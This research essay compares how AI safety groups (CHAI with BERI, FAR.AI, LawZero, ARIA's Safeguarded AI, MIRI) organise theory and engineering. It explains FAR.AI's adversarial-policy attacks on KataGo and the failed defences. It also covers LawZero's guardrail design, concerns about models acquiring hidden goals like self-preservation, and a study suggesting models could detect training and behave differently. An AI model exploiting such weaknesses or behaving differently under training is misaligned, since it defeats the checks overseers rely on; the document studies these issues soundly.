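The first role listed for CHAI was a machine-learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published results in a form the lab could use, implement theoretical algorithms and measure which performed best. CHAI's existing research agenda would determine the work, but BERI's executive director would first assess each task's likely impact and whether someone else would do it anyway. The most ambitious plan was for engineers to help CHAI develop an AI virtual assistant,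 which would be a natural place to test a theory about machines that learn what their users want.

BERI budgeted $241,400 for all of CHAI's contractors over 18 months, or about $161,000 a year. That is roughly one research engineer's salary at the Center for AI Safety, so the first grant could not have paid for much of an engineering team.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy recommended all the grants in the table. Its 2017 announcement mentioned research engineers only as people BERI might hire in future. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the first grant solely for engineers to January 2019 in its grant record *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It also recorded a larger grant for CHAI that included a year of support for machine-learning researchers on BERI's staff.

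| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine-learning research engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine-learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A compute cluster, other compute and a part-time system administrator |
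| After February 2022 | $500,000, later $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and compute for CHAI's interns |

The cluster grant Open Philanthropy recommended was four and a half times the January 2019 grant for engineers. If all the money had gone on hardware, it would have bought at least five machines with eight A100s each, or 40 GPUs, at the price Khandelwal and colleagues estimated. Open Philanthropy announced that the next grant went to interns, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives its increased amount as of May 2025. Over about five years, Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI through BERI moved from engineers to machines and students.

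### Cody Wild and Steven Wang

CHAI's *Our People* lists two research engineers who worked there from 2018 to 2021. Cody Wild had been a data scientist in industry, where she helped develop neural networks that detect malicious files. Steven Wang had studied at Berkeley and interned at CHAI. The directory lists BERI as the employer of Russell's assistant but gives no employer for the two engineers. Their dates roughly match the grants, so BERI probably paid for at least part of their work. But both started before the January 2019 grant, so any BERI money in their first months must have come from another source.

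The clearest example of their work is a study of *imitation learning*, in which a machine learns a task by copying demonstrations. Demonstrations are expensive, so researchers had hoped to need fewer of them by first training a network to summarise images in a useful way, for example by predicting the next frame of a video. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer et al., 2022) tested whether this preparation, called representation learning, helps. Wild was one of three equal first authors, with Xin Chen of the University of Hong Kong and Sam Toyer, a doctoral student at Berkeley. Wang was also among the 12 authors.

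The team built a framework that let them change each part of a method separately. They used it to run five kinds of representation learning on ten tasks, with at least five random seeds for each result. They also tried a much simpler technique called image augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the same images.

On one task, making a simulated cheetah run, plain copying scored 617 on average and copying with augmentation scored 690. When the team used the five representation learning methods to pretrain the network, the best scored 687 and two others did worse than plain copying. Averaged across the study, representation learning beat plain copying, but well-tuned augmentation gave the same benefit with less trouble.

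This negative result is useful, and the work behind it closely matches the duties in BERI's proposal, since the team reproduced existing methods and measured which worked. BERI had argued that such tasks do little for a young academic's career. Here they led to a paper with a doctoral student as joint first author, so the work of engineers and students overlapped more than BERI had supposed.

But the study didn't test CHAI's theory. Imitation learning is related to assistance games, because both involve learning from what people do. But the methods the study tested came from computer vision and other areas of machine learning, and no score would have counted against the idea that machines should be uncertain about human preferences.

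### The *imitation* library

The same is largely true of the software library *imitation*, which Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues described in a paper of the same name (2022). Of the library's seven algorithms, three try to work out a person's goal from their behaviour, three copy the behaviour, and one learns from people's choices between examples. All seven have the same interface, so a researcher can replace one with another without rewriting the experiment. The developers checked the algorithms against earlier results and wrote automated tests that cover 98% of the code.

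Reliable code like this can save other groups weeks of work, and a wrong implementation could make a good algorithm look bad. The library is also closer to CHAI's theory than the study of images is, because a machine that assists people must infer what they want. But the library does not implement an assistance game.

It is harder to tell how much BERI contributed to the library. Wang, Toyer and Russell are among the paper's ten authors, but it appeared in 2022, after Wang had left CHAI. By then Gleave was running FAR.AI, and Nora Belrose, another author, worked there too. Most likely, CHAI's engineers and students did some of the early work and FAR.AI helped to finish it. If so, the grants for engineers paid for only part of *imitation*.

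There is much less public record of the virtual assistant. Russell did not include it among the 14 main results he listed for CHAI's first four years, and he still named personal digital assistants as one possible place to show that the theory worked. CHAI began to test assistance games with real people, but Russell named neither Wild nor Wang as an author of the resulting papers. CHAI's students and professors seem to have connected the theory to experiments themselves, while the engineers worked mostly on related problems.

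### Whether anyone judged the help

Open Philanthropy renewed its support ten months after the grant for engineers, so it was presumably satisfied. It doesn't seem to have published an assessment of what the engineers achieved. Russell's report describes many papers but doesn't compare projects with and without an engineer.

BERI published a survey of its collaborators, which it sent to 58 people at 14 university collaborations in January 2022. The 28 who replied thought that, on average, 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their effort. Only one respondent reported that BERI had made any projects slower.

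These figures probably overstate how much BERI helped. Fewer than half of the recipients answered, and those who did were guessing what would have happened without a free service they might want again. The survey also covered all of BERI's work. Respondents praised quick replies and relief from paperwork, and none of the published comments mentioned research code. BERI had mainly surveyed people it helped in 2021, the year both engineers left, so the results are good evidence about its administrative help but almost none about its engineers.

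### From engineers to operations

Nobody appears to have announced the end of the engineering scheme. The last grant that clearly paid for machine-learning staff covered one year from late 2019. Wild went to Google, and Wang took a master's degree in Zurich. CHAI's directory still lists a research engineer, Ian Baker, who works with the scientist Jonathan Stray, but it does not connect Baker with BERI.

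Sawyer Bernath took over BERI in 2020, according to the entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Good Ventures recorded that BERI received $150,000 in January of that year to find new collaborators. In 2022 BERI was still offering to hire experts for research support, as well as to buy equipment and food and manage an Uber account for travel.

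By April 2026, BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants for 2025. Its advertisement for a deputy director listed accounting, grant management, contracts and legal compliance across borders, but no engineering. BERI was also recruiting an assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac, who had worked with CHAI as a doctoral student and now runs a robotics lab at Princeton. The assistant would start at ten hours a week and help with operations, publications and outreach. BERI preferred candidates with some knowledge of robotics or AI.

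A plausible reason for the change is that BERI's original idea of a shared pool suited bookkeeping and event planning better than research engineering. An accountant who understands one university's grant rules can soon learn another's, but an engineer who has spent a year on imitation learning knows one lab's code and methods, which may be of little use to the next lab.

### FAR.AI's attack on KataGo

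Wild's other notable project at CHAI had a more lasting influence. In 2020 she, Gleave, Russell and three colleagues published *Adversarial Policies*, which showed that one simulated robot could make another fail at a game by acting seemingly at random. The second robot had looked reliable in ordinary tests. Russell presented the result as evidence for the view, already common at CHAI, that systems that seem dependable may have serious hidden faults.

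The robots were not very good at their games, though, so a better player might have been harder to fool. Gleave took up this question at FAR.AI, which Gleave describes as a nonprofit that incubates and accelerates new alignment research agendas. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. (The first author is Tony Wang of MIT, not CHAI's engineer Steven Wang.)

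KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and the program can also search possible continuations before it moves. The team estimated that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

There were theoretical reasons to expect such a program to be robust. An idealised form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play may instead cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player can keep learning to beat its latest strategy without becoming safe against all three moves. But other researchers had argued that in games like Go these cycles become rarer as players improve. If so, few opponents should be able to beat a program far above human level while losing to weaker players.

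### How the attack worked

Wang and colleagues trained a second network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not read its parameters. It could win only by making legal moves.

Training differed from ordinary self-play in two ways. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary program assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, which would have been a bad assumption here.

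The attacker started with random parameters and would have lost almost every game at first, so the team matched it against an early version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to one that searched further ahead. It learned even from lost games, because its network also had to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board at the end.

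The first attack worked by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when it seemed to be far ahead, and the attacker then passed too and won on points because its few scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring a large area. The attack arguably exploited the scoring rules, since human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but KataGo's developers had trained it to use those rules.

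The team then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The patched version was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when neither searched ahead. The team trained a new attacker the same way against the patched version, and it exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo apparently did not detect the danger in time.

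| Attack | KataGo version | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Early pass | Original | 8 | 15%, or 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly |
| Ring capture | Patched | No search | 100% |
| Ring capture | Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring capture | Original | 10 million | 72% |

The early pass almost stopped working once KataGo searched a little, unless the attacker did a lot of extra computation. The ring capture is much more impressive, because even an enormous search did not protect KataGo in most games. The two results against the patched version each come from more than 1,000 games, so luck can't explain them.

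Amateurs can beat both attackers, even though the attackers beat a program that beats professionals. The ring capture also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

### What happened when people tried to fix it

Wang and colleagues reported that adding games against the attack to KataGo's training did not remove the underlying weakness. This matters more than the original win rates, because a program that loses to one odd strategy may only need a few more examples, whereas one that still has the weakness after seeing them has probably only learned to handle particular positions. In 2024 Tom Tseng of FAR.AI and colleagues tested three defences: two kinds of additional training and a different network architecture. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring capture.

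The experiments bear on game theory. They don't contradict the proof about idealised self-play, because KataGo's training doesn't meet the proof's conditions, but they do count against the expectation that real programs become hard to exploit once they are strong enough. The team chose KataGo because they thought it would be an unusually hard target, and repeated losses by the attacker would have supported that expectation. Russell was a co-author, but the theory of assistance games did not determine the experiment's design, and the results don't seem to have changed that theory.

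### Who supplied what

The idea came from the university. *Adversarial Policies* had already described an attacker that acts in a shared environment and wins by exploiting its opponent's mistakes. Gleave, Russell, fellow Berkeley professor Sergey Levine, and CHAI doctoral student Michael Dennis worked on both that paper and the Go paper.

Gleave was both a Berkeley doctoral student and the head of FAR.AI. He and Tony Wang were equal first authors. Of the 11 authors, five had a FAR.AI affiliation and five a Berkeley one, counting Gleave in both. Tseng, Belrose and Joseph Miller were only at FAR.AI, while Kellin Pelrine was also at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal. FAR.AI probably did a large share of the engineering, but the affiliations don't show who wrote which code or who paid for the GPUs.

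The early-pass attack took 20.4 days on one V100, an older research GPU, so it would have taken about five days on the four GPUs that were typical in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. For all the attacks together, the team used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which was over 15,000 V100-equivalent days. If the share was close to 14%, the work would have taken about 2,100 GPU-days, or almost a year and a half on four V100s. A well-equipped lab could have managed this, but most academics would have had to stop after the early-pass attack, which would have been easy to dismiss on its own.

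It is less clear that FAR.AI produced the result sooner. The Go paper came about two and a half years after *Adversarial Policies*, which is slow for a test of the earlier idea, though nobody had stated the claim about superhuman programs in 2020. Another group, Timbers and colleagues, developed a similar method at about the same time and tried it on a proprietary copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. They won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when it examined 800 positions per move. FAR.AI and its partners went considerably further by attacking a program that searched far more deeply and testing the method on other programs.

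### Serving an agenda and setting one

BERI lent engineers to CHAI, while FAR.AI is closer to a partner organisation. The lent engineers did not stay especially close to CHAI's main theory, assistance games, even though the theorists decided what they worked on. The lab has roughly 25 doctoral students and many projects that could use a good programmer, but few of those projects test the theory directly. The engineers worked where they could help, which was sensible for the lab but left assistance games mostly to others.

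FAR.AI had more freedom to choose questions that suited its engineers. Go was a good choice because every game has a winner, the opponent is free to download, and a hidden weakness shows up as a loss. Failure is much harder to define for an assistance game with real people. As a result, FAR.AI ran a clearer experiment than the lent engineers did, though on a question less central to the professors' theory.

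The other large difference is continuity. When Wild and Wang left CHAI, their papers and code remained, but no engineering group had the job of continuing the work. At FAR.AI, Tseng, Pelrine and Gleave all moved from the attack to studying defences, and Gleave had finished his doctorate by then. Graduating students normally take this kind of experience to a new job or subject, but an organisation can keep it for as long as its donors keep paying.

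FAR.AI still depended on the university for its start. Gleave spent about five years at CHAI before the Go paper appeared, and he first worked on adversarial policies there with an engineer whose work BERI's grants may well have funded. If they did, the scheme's most important result came from FAR.AI, an organisation the grants were not meant to create.

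## Organisations founded to build a theory: LawZero and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build an AI system that he and his colleagues had described only on paper. By then the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that also began with a theory. ARIA planned for mathematicians, mostly at universities, to lay the groundwork and for a new nonprofit to do the machine learning. Bengio was the programme's scientific director, according to ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024). LawZero is still operating, but ARIA cancelled the planned nonprofit before it was founded.

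### A predictor with no goals

Bengio, a professor of computer science at Université de Montréal, helped lay the foundations of modern deep learning. He turned his research towards safety in 2023, worried by how fast private laboratories were progressing. He and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe agents as having intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. A Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but its only action would be to estimate probabilities, and it would not prefer one outcome to another.

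Developers first train language models to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people like. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both steps can give a model goals that nobody specified, such as self-preservation. They propose changing both the data and the training, which would require engineers to build four things.

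One is a *contextualizer*, which turns raw text into statements that are true or false. Suppose an old advertisement claims that cigarettes soothe the throat. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, while the contextualizer would record that a certain company made this claim in a certain year, which is true even if the claim is false. It would record only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs as facts. Whether cigarettes soothe the throat is a separate, unobserved statement, and the system has to estimate its probability from all the records.

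The *Predictor* is the neural network that makes these estimates. Given a statement and some context, it approximates the probability that an ideal Bayesian learner would assign after seeing the same data. Its training must never depend on what its answers cause in the world. Engineers may not even choose between two saved copies of the network by comparing how well their predictions turned out after release, because that would favour a network that makes its own predictions come true.

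An *Explainer* proposes hidden facts that might bear on a question. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close this year, and the Explainer suggests that its cables are corroded. The Predictor puts the probability of corrosion at 0.7, and the probability of closure at 0.5 with corrosion and 0.1 without it. Averaging gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. If the Predictor's direct answer was 0.2, its probabilities are inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency. When the data contain a claim, the Explainer must always include the claim's truth among the possible facts, so the Predictor is trained to estimate the probability of facts even in subjects where nearly all the data are opinions.

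Finally, a *Guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate how much a proposed answer or action would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with staying silent. If the chance rises from 0.1% to 1%, the odds go up about tenfold, or by 2.3 on a natural logarithmic scale. With a threshold of 1 on that scale, the system would withhold the answer. The Guardrail could also check the actions of other AI systems, which is probably its most important use in the near future.

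### A theorem with two unknown numbers

No real network will match the ideal learner exactly, so some will make dangerous mistakes. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with harms that require many coordinated mistakes, where the Predictor underestimates the danger again and again. They bound the probability that training produces such a network:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R comes from sorting all possible Predictors into groups with about the same training loss. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the parameters are random, as they are before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

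The theorem does little more than multiply these two numbers, and nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because coordinated mistakes are rare among random networks. Rarity alone proves little, since networks that write English are also rare among random networks, yet training produces them. They reply that this happens because writing English lowers the loss, whereas nothing in a Predictor's training rewards dangerous behaviour, so C should be small.

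One objection is that a network might develop goals of its own because they help it predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network could do harm only by making the coordinated mistakes, and that these remain rare at every level of loss. The reply is plausible, but it nearly restates the assumption that R and C are small.

They also give a mathematical definition of training that ignores consequences, and concede that outsiders could hardly test whether a system meets it. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down a step at a time, and the published prediction influences the direction. A Predictor that meets the definition can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5, the mirror image of 5, the same way. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. How much the definition would prevent in a realistic setting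 is an open question.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem's guarantee applies to only one component. It doesn't cover misuse, errors from too little data, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between Predictors.

### LawZero's money, staff and ties to Montreal

LawZero launched in 2025 with more than 15 researchers and had about 30 employees by 2026. It described its technical staff as researchers and didn't say how many were engineers. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), Bengio expected the $30 million he had raised to pay for about 18 months of basic research, which would be until about the end of 2026. The $30 million was twelve times what Timaeus had for 2025. Bengio wasn't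 worried about raising more and thought governments might contribute.

Mila, the nonprofit AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, incubated LawZero and became its operating partner. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported that Bengio planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on LawZero. His website now describes him as Mila's scientific adviser, LawZero's co-president and scientific director, and a full professor at Université de Montréal. Unlike Murfet, he has kept his university post while directing LawZero's research.

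LawZero announced no similar agreement with the university, so the two seem to be connected through individual researchers. The 2026 paper on the Predictor has 16 authors, ten of whom list LawZero as an affiliation. Two of the ten, Bengio and Oliver Richardson, also list Université de Montréal, and a third, Adam Oberman, lists McGill University. The six authors without a LawZero affiliation come from other institutions, including Berkeley and Oxford. LawZero therefore employs many of its own theorists, whereas Timaeus at first had to rely on Melbourne for them.

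### Few experiments, and none on a Predictor

In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. Six months later, the contextualizer was still a list of requirements, and Bengio and colleagues said they had no finished algorithm for it. The rest of the design depends on the contextualizer, because a Predictor trained on badly sorted claims would treat some opinions as facts. Besides implementing the theory, the engineers have to find out whether anyone can meet its requirements.

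The design has changed since 2025. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the original long-term plan, which was to train a world model and an inference machine from scratch, possibly with GFlowNets, a method Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. The Explainer and Predictor of 2026 are defined much more precisely. These changes seem to have come from further theoretical work, since the 2026 paper gives arguments and proofs for them and reports no experiment that led to them.

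LawZero's *Research* page lists an experiment by Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues. They disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while the models read one sentence, either by switching off some activations (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used dropout during training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained and behave differently.

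That is a useful warning about existing models and supports Bengio's reasons for wanting an alternative, but it doesn't test whether a Predictor would be honest or free of goals. LawZero clearly shows only one of the four signs of integration, an overlap of people, since Fornasiere, Richardson and Bengio worked on both the theory and the experiment.

LawZero does not appear to have published any experiment on a trained Predictor, even a very small one, by late November 2026, 21 months after the original proposal. The academics whom Hao and colleagues surveyed typically finished a project in about four months. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LawZero is trying to build a new kind of system, but some of LawZero's assumptions look testable on a small scale.

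Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will favour factual explanations because one fact can account for many people's claims. They also assume that it will distinguish facts from claims even in subjects where it has seen only claims. They say that both assumptions need to be validated. To test them, a team could invent a small world, generate true measurements and unreliable witnesses, and train a network without any of the measurements about one subject. If the network then repeated the majority opinion on that subject even when the witnesses' track records supported a different answer, that would count against the theory. The team could use hand-labelled data and run the test before the contextualizer is ready.

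Researchers have begun to test one part of the proposal on existing models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether leading language models, without special training, already give consistent probabilities of the kind in the bridge example when they have to infer the hidden fact from evidence. Earlier studies found that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to one. If the newest models are consistent, LawZero's training would lose one advantage, but the main argument for it would remain, because a model can give consistent probabilities and still choose them to please or manipulate someone.

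### ARIA's gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed Safeguarded AI and was its first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a *gatekeeper*, a procedure that lets an AI system operate only once there is a proof that it is very unlikely to cause harm. LawZero's Guardrail relies on a neural network's estimate of the risk, while Dalrymple wanted a guarantee checkable by a simple program.

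One of his examples was balancing an electricity grid. Experts and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the grid, called a *world model*, and a precise safety requirement. The requirement might be that the grid's controller has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. A powerful AI that nobody fully trusts would then design the controller and search for a proof that it meets the requirement.

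The AI would also have to supply a *proof certificate*, which contains enough information for a simple program to confirm the result. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. People would have to trust only the checking program, the world model and the requirement. But if the model left out a type of cable fault, a valid proof would offer no protection against it.

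### How the parts would have fitted together

ARIA funded 22 theory projects to work on the mathematics, 16 of them led by universities, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page of funded projects. Three were at Oxford. Together the projects would produce a single definition of languages for world models, requirements and certificates. It would be about as long as a dissertation, and software developers would turn it into working tools.

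The new nonprofit would train AI systems to write world models, reason consistently about them and check plans for safety. It would also train controllers, with a backup to take over whenever a check failed. Application teams in fields such as energy and health care would test the results, and their measurements would help show whether the nonprofit had succeeded.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered one nonprofit £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. ARIA barred universities and for-profit companies from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security, though a university could help create a separate nonprofit. ARIA was more concerned about theft or misuse of the technology than about engineers' pay and slow hiring. That concern did not motivate any of the arrangements in Melbourne or Berkeley.

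ARIA expected detailed plans before it committed the money. It set aside £1 million for up to five small teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. The winner also had to bring at least £3.6 million from other donors. ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.

The timetable shows how much the parts depended on one another:

| Date | Planned handover |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The nonprofit approves the requirements for the software tools |
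| September 2026 | The theorists give the software developers a full definition of the languages |
| August–September 2027 | The developers hand the finished tools to the nonprofit |
| End of 2027 | The application teams deliver products or pilot projects |

The nonprofit would have approved requirements for the tools four months before the theorists finished defining what the tools had to express. Its engineers would have had the finished software for only about four months before the programme ended. They could have worked with early versions, and ARIA planned quarterly workshops where the teams could agree on formats. But if the engineers had found in late 2027 that the languages were awkward for machine learning, the theorists would have had almost no time to change them.

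Dalrymple had seen part of this problem in 2024. He listed as open questions how each part could start before the others had finished, and whether ARIA could attract strong enough people to Britain for the machine learning. He also brought forward an early round of application projects so that users could influence the theory. One of the teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, which gave the mathematicians some contact with users before the nonprofit existed.

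### Why ARIA cancelled the nonprofit

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues near the October application deadline that he would probably select nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

His reason was that AI had improved faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. He said the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and he cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. He now expected AI companies to produce many of the abilities the programme needed without ARIA's help, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

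ARIA had partly prepared for this. In the call, it asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, and how much of that improvement general AI progress would have produced anyway. By the autumn, ARIA's own answer to that question had made the grant hard to justify.

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*. She confirmed that ARIA had moved the £18 million to the software tools and the theory behind them. She wrote that governments and companies had become less likely to agree in time on gatekeepers for powerful AI, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Her main example of rapid progress was Claude Opus 4.6, which had rewritten a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, a job that might take a person two to 17 weeks.

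ARIA also changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The original plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI systems from the public, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now says that events have disproved this.

Dalrymple's reason is convincing for some of the nonprofit's tasks, because AI companies want models that write code and proofs, and a general model that does both well could replace a specialised one. The reason is less convincing for training controllers that come with safety proofs and a reliable backup, since companies have no obvious incentive to develop those for a power grid. ARIA still lists such systems as possible applications, but its first projects are in cybersecurity, and nobody has taken over all of the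 nonprofit's work.

### What happened to the theory

The pivot hardly changed the theorists' task. ARIA did not change their contracts, funding or objectives. Ammann's 2026 description of the theory repeats much of Dalrymple's from 2024, including a technical condition on the states that a model may contain. The main difference is that she expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the languages.

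This stability suggests that the mathematics was general enough to survive the change, that it had never depended closely on the machine learning, or both. A language for describing uncertain systems is useful for verifying a firewall as well as a power grid. But the planned nonprofit was the partner best placed to tell the theorists what a learning system could use, and its cancellation left that job to the software developers and cybersecurity teams.

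Those teams may do it more quickly than the nonprofit would have. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a call, opened in September 2026, for teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate group will attack each finished system. Within months of the work, a successful attack would reveal a gap in the stated assumptions or in what the team chose to prove. It would be weaker evidence of whether the mathematicians' most general languages are right, because a team can verify software with older methods.

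Dalrymple thinks the tools will become more useful as AI improves. Companies could also train their models to write proofs with the tools, and the improved models would make the tools more useful still. Ammann is more cautious about how much AI agents can help. She lists this as an open question because it depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. A proof checker catches a false proof, but people still have to notice when an agent has written a misleading requirement.

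### Could AI progress overtake LawZero too?

Dalrymple's argument for stopping doesn't apply directly to LawZero. He expected companies to supply the missing capabilities, but Bengio wants a system without goals, and companies are mostly building agents that pursue goals. Better agents make the Guardrail more useful if LawZero finishes it in time. Bengio also told Axios that his training principle is completely different but can use many of machine learning's recent advances.

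The greater danger is that companies may release very capable agents before anyone has trained a good Predictor, in which case a finished theory will not protect people from them. LawZero could adapt an existing model as an early guardrail, but that model would have learned from ordinary text and human approval, which are the sources of hidden goals that the theory is meant to remove. Much of the argument for the guardrail's safety would therefore no longer apply.

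ARIA could change course cheaply because it had not yet paid anyone to build the machine-learning systems. The proposals cost it at most £1 million, though the applicants also lost months of work. LawZero has a staff, a scientific director and a public identity tied to one idea, so abandoning that idea would be much harder. Its donors could follow ARIA and fund the next stage in steps, starting with a small Predictor that has a real chance of failing.

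## Theorists and engineers with one employer: MIRI and ARC

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, abandoned an idea for which it had hired engineers. It employed theorists and engineers in the same place, yet in 2020 it judged the programme to have largely failed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another Berkeley nonprofit, also does both theory and experiments and has produced more results. Resolution's founders expect a single organisation to keep ideas moving between theory and practice, and MIRI and ARC are two cases in which that work was not split between a university and a nonprofit.

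### MIRI hires programmers

For years MIRI had mainly needed mathematicians. Its 2014 agenda included, for example, the question of how a system should reason about a much larger world that contains it. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the aim *deconfusion*, which means being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

In 2017 MIRI took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. Most of what it published about them is in its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). Gradient descent produces neural networks that even their developers struggle to understand, so MIRI wanted an equally general optimisation method whose results people could understand from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and to turn some of the deeper alignment problems into computer experiments.

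The engineers' job was to build software for testing the theorists' intuitions and tools for repeating such tests quickly. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with the help of an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could help. Applicants did not need a doctorate or experience in machine learning or research, but they had to work in Berkeley.

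Much of the code was in Haskell, a language that checks whether a program's parts fit together before the program runs. MIRI promised recruits clear feedback, such as "did my code type-check?" Type-checking is a weak test of a theory, because it catches a program that tries to add a number to a word but not one that correctly implements a mistaken idea about intelligence. Soares admitted that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. It was therefore hard to show by experiment that the theorists were wrong.

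MIRI had money for the programme. It announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy and another of $600,000 from BERI, about two and a half times what BERI had first budgeted for all of CHAI's contractors. MIRI wanted ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019, but hiring was slow, with a net gain of two by its 2018 fundraiser. The computer scientist Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun joined in the summer of 2018, and MIRI began to run workshops for engineers.

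### Results kept private

Around the same time, MIRI decided to keep new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that a real insight into optimisation might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Privacy also saved the time spent writing for outsiders, and MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody outside would hear their ideas.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and judging recruits would be harder, donors would have less information, and outside researchers couldn't build on its work or criticise it. The loss of criticism matters most here, because outsiders can sometimes see that an experiment doesn't test what its designers think it tests.

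Even results that MIRI was willing to describe could be hard to check. Soares wrote that he had solved the original version of *tiling agents*, the problem of how a system can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was not putting much time into writing papers.

### "Largely failed"

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

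Those three explanations have different implications for how to organise research. If the engineering was at fault, better engineers or closer contact with the theorists might have saved the programme. If the theory was wrong, the engineers may have done their job by helping to expose it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or apply the four signs of integration, because MIRI published no prediction, program or failed experiment that would help.

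Soares said the work had moved too slowly for the time he thought remained before very capable AI. A lack of money probably wasn't the cause, since MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020, about three times what Timaeus had for 2025. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them, others tried to rescue the programme, and the rest turned to new experiments.

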